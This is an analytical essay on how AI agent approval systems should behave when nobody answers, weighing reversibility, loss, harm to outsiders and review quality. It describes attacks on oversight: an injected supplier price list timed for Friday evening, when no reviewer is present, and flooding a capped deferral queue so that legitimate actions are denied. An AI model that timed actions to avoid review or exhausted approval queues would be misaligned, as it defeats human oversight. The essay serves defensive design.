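Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, separate permission from the conditions attached to it. Their system takes a request q and a set of policies Π and returns

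Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ),

where d is the decision and Γ is a list of obligations, which can include human approval. The system can therefore permit a payment in principle while still requiring someone to approve it. On that logic, a payment that nobody approves has an unmet condition, so the system should end the request or keep holding it.

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, leaves more room for proceeding by default. In one of his tiers, the agent notifies the user and proceeds unless the user cancels within a short window, such as 30 seconds. His example is drafting an email, since a bad draft harms nobody. He wants explicit confirmation before the agent sends an email.

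Products don't necessarily follow this advice. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* found that four of five tested programs wait for an answer with no time limit. Waiting indefinitely may suit a developer who will soon return to the same screen better than it suits a company whose requests go to a shared queue.

Public bodies have been less specific. The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists the abilities this involves, such as monitoring for anomalies, intervening and overriding the system. The list doesn't settle whether an unanswered action may run. A company could argue that a veto button meets the requirement, but the argument is weak if the button appears at 02:00, when nobody is on duty.

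### An attacker can choose the hour

The basic argument for denial by default is that reviewers are often away, and a cancelled action is usually easier to correct than a completed one.

Deliberate attacks strengthen the case. Suppose the purchasing manager watches the queue from 09:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and catches 60% of the harmful actions she sees. With a two-hour wait, she can see anything the agent prepares between 07:00 and 17:00 on those days, a window that covers 50 of the week's 168 hours. If the agent's own mistakes are spread evenly over the week, she sees about 30% of all mistakes and stops about 18% of the total.

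An attacker doesn't have to leave the timing to chance. He can send the supplier's "updated price list", with instructions to the agent hidden inside, at 18:00 on Friday. Under default-proceed, the manager sees none of the resulting actions in time. Under default-cancel, the Friday order expires, and he has to try again while she is at her desk, where she stops 60% of such orders. (He might then try to bury the order among dozens of harmless ones, since people pay less attention to a long queue.)

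The break-even rule depends on the share of harmful actions being the same under both defaults. That may not hold when there is an attacker, because proceeding by default gives him a reason to time his attacks for when nobody is reviewing. A designer whose agent reads email or web pages from strangers should therefore assume that a much larger share of unreviewed actions is harmful than the agent's ordinary error rate would suggest.

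The wait would have to be longer than 64 hours to outlast the manager's weekend. It would be simpler to count only her working hours, so that a two-hour wait starting at 16:00 on Friday ends at 10:00 on Monday.

AWS suggests using the time of day to judge how risky a request is, which could let a routine order proceed at 14:00 but not at 02:00. It also warns against leaving that judgement to a language model that has read the same untrusted text as the agent, because the text could cause the model to classify the request as harmless. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends that software assume someone is watching only if the work began with a message that person typed. This prevents a hidden instruction in a price list from being mistaken for a person's message, but the person may have left after typing.

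### What cancelling costs

The obvious drawback of default-cancel is that work lapses. Escalation reduces this while still requiring someone to approve the action before it is released. If the manager has two hours to review the 18:00 email and the night manager then has one more, someone gets to see it by 21:00. But the night manager may know nothing about stock levels, so escalation could raise the review rate while lowering the detection rate.

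Under an open-ended hold, too, the action runs only if someone approves it, and nobody has to prepare the request again. A non-blocking hold, as in the business software that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes, also keeps the agent from stalling, which is AWS's objection. A stronger objection is that some requests go out of date. An order based on today's price and stock level should expire, whereas a request to delete last year's drafts can wait because it will mean the same thing in three weeks.

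Because AARM caps the number of deferred actions, an attacker who can't get a harmful action approved may still be able to block useful ones. Suppose the cap is 20, and a malicious web page leads the agent to attempt 20 unclear password changes, which the software defers. If the agent then prepares a legitimate change that would also have been deferred, the software denies it at once because the queue is full, and no reviewer sees it. Errico lists denial-of-service attacks on the AARM system itself as out of scope.

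Removing the cap would be worse, because the reviewer's queue could then grow without limit. AARM's cap applies to each session separately, so a flood in one session needn't block another. SafeAI merges identical requests that arrive within five minutes, which stops a simple loop but not an attacker who varies the wording. A designer could also reserve some places in the queue for each kind of action, so that password changes can't crowd out purchases.

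The most damaging response to default-cancel is for users to turn approval off, because they then have less protection than they would from a looser default that they kept on. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already start with permission checks bypassed. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that harmless requests push people towards more permissive settings, though its author had seen this only once.

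It is difficult to ask for approval less often without missing attacks, which complicates the usual suggestion to ask only about serious actions. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs, which included 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action.

| Rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions held, out of 29 |
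|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about every action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| Also ask before data could leave, once the agent has read any | 1,904 | 29 |

Asking only about severe actions led to 43% fewer requests than asking about every change, but held half as many attacks. The third rule held all 29 attacks with nine extra requests, but its whole advantage came from treating web page visits as a possible way for data to leak. The runs were recordings in which nobody answered the requests, so they don't show whether the held attacks would have been stopped.

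### Five criteria for requiring a person's release

Reversibility is the most common test. Magentic-UI (2025), a research system for supervising agents, labels each action as always, maybe or never irreversible. It prompts the user about actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and runs those that never are, such as scrolling, without prompting. A second model determines whether to prompt the user about the "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button.

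Waghmare and Sufi are more exact about what undoing an action requires. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person responsible must be able to restore it alone. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change. An email to a supplier fails the last requirement as soon as it arrives. A payment usually fails the second, because getting the money back requires the bank or the recipient to cooperate.

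Even a complete backup may not be enough to undo an agent's mistake without losing other work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, someone else edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the old copy removed both the agent's mistake and the other person's edits.

A system that used reversibility alone to decide which actions to hold would hold far too many. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 above the lowest class, 115 (57%) fell into the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, the new ratings matched the draft labels only half the time. In most of the disagreements, the review put the tool in a less reversible class, so the true share may be higher.

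The *size of the loss* separates the serious cases from the rest. Nobody can unsend a calendar invitation, but a wrong one wastes only a few minutes. The relevant loss is the worst plausible result of the particular action, so an email that can order any quantity is riskier than one that the software limits to 500 parts.

*Harm to people who never agreed* needs separate attention because the break-even rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A company that lets its agent email customer records saves staff time, but a mistake exposes the customers' data. The company should either count the customers' loss in full or require someone to approve a held email before it is sent, for much the same reason that a new drug needs approval before sale. But cancelling an action may also harm outsiders, so it isn't always the better default for them.

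The *cost of a lapse*, C in the break-even rule, can rise with time, so a default that is right at first may later become wrong.

The quality of review determines whether affirmative release is enough protection, though the break-even rule doesn't include it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether reviewers detect problems and how well they intervene, instead of just checking that an approval button exists. If reviewers rarely notice bad actions, the designer should restrict what the agent can do or add another check.

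Who reviews the action also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that an agent's user is often also its overseer. Someone who believed a fake invoice and asked the agent to pay it will probably approve the payment too, however carefully she reads the approval request. Microsoft's toolkit can require several people to approve an action, which would help as long as they check the invoice separately.

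### Six actions compared

The table below is the author's analysis. It assumes an ordinary business whose reviewer is often away, and different facts would change some of the answers.

| Action | Can the owner undo it? | Worst plausible loss | Others at risk | Cost of a lapse | Can a reviewer judge it? | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a code branch | Yes, from a saved version | Small | Nobody before the merge | A night's work | Yes, at the merge | Proceed |
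| Sending a calendar invitation | Only by sending a cancellation | Small | Invitees lose a few minutes | A missed slot | Easily | Proceed after a short wait |
| Emailing a supplier | No, once it arrives | Thousands of dollars | The supplier | Usually small, sometimes a stopped production line | Yes, if the quantity is clear | Escalate, then cancel |
| Paying a new payee | Rarely without help | The whole payment | Whoever was really owed the money | Usually a late fee | Only by checking the bank details elsewhere | Cancel; two people must release it |
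| Deleting a production database | Only as far as the last backup | Possibly the business | Customers | Almost nothing | Poorly | Never run it from the queue |
| Renewing an expiring safety certificate | Yes, while the old one is valid | An hour's repair | Workers, if it lapses | Possibly lives | Fairly easily | Escalate early, proceed before expiry |

A *code branch* is a separate line of changes that stays out of the main project until someone merges it. The edit can therefore proceed unreviewed, like the plans in Devin and Jules, unless saving it automatically publishes the code.

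The choice of default depends most on the details in the supplier row, because the break-even rule favours sending the email if cancelling it would stop the production line. A company could let the agent reorder up to 500 of a part from its usual supplier and require a person to approve any larger order. The mistaken order for 4,000 would then expire if nobody approved it.

AARM and Microsoft's sample policy both forbid an agent from deleting a production database, rather than holding the action for a person to approve. Requiring approval may not prevent a dangerous deletion, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Companies rarely need to delete a production database, and seldom urgently, so an engineer can do it without the agent.

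### When doing nothing is dangerous

The digital certificate in the last row proves a device's identity to other machines. Suppose a factory's gas detectors use it to connect to the control room. An agent prepares the renewal and asks for approval, but the engineer is on holiday. Default-cancel would let the certificate expire. The control room would then reject the detectors' connection and stop receiving their alarms, though nobody had decided to disconnect them.

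The best default depends on how much time is left before expiry. Suppose 1% of renewals are faulty, and a faulty one costs $2,000 to repair. The break-even ratio is again 99. A month before expiry, a lapsed request costs about $5, because the agent can ask again the next day. The ratio of repair cost to lapse cost is 400, so the request should lapse. On the last day, a lapse could leave the factory without alarms. Even if that costs only $50,000, the ratio is 0.04 and the renewal should go ahead.

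The agent should therefore start asking weeks in advance and escalate each time nobody answers. If it has to proceed without an answer, it should keep the old certificate in place until the detectors have connected with the new one, so that a faulty renewal doesn't cut them off.

None of this applies to a certificate stating that an inspector has examined a boiler. Renewing it without an inspection would create a false record and could keep dangerous equipment running. If nobody has inspected the boiler by the deadline, the certificate should lapse and the boiler should be shut down.

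Security work has similar cases. Errico's own example of an action to defer is an agent that starts replacing passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance hours. If the agent is responding to a leaked key, denying the action on timeout leaves the thief with a working key. But an attacker might also want the keys replaced, to lock out their owners, so proceeding isn't obviously safe either. Disabling only the leaked key, in a way an engineer can reverse in the morning, would limit the damage from either mistake.

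AARM doesn't let a deferred action run just because time has run out, but it does let agents act without human review. An operator can write a rule beforehand that allows the agent to renew a certificate on its last day if only the expiry date changes. The agent would then renew it without a waiting period in which someone could veto the renewal. For urgent actions like this one, AARM allows less human control than default-proceed would, unless the operator also has the agent warn the engineer several days before the rule takes effect.
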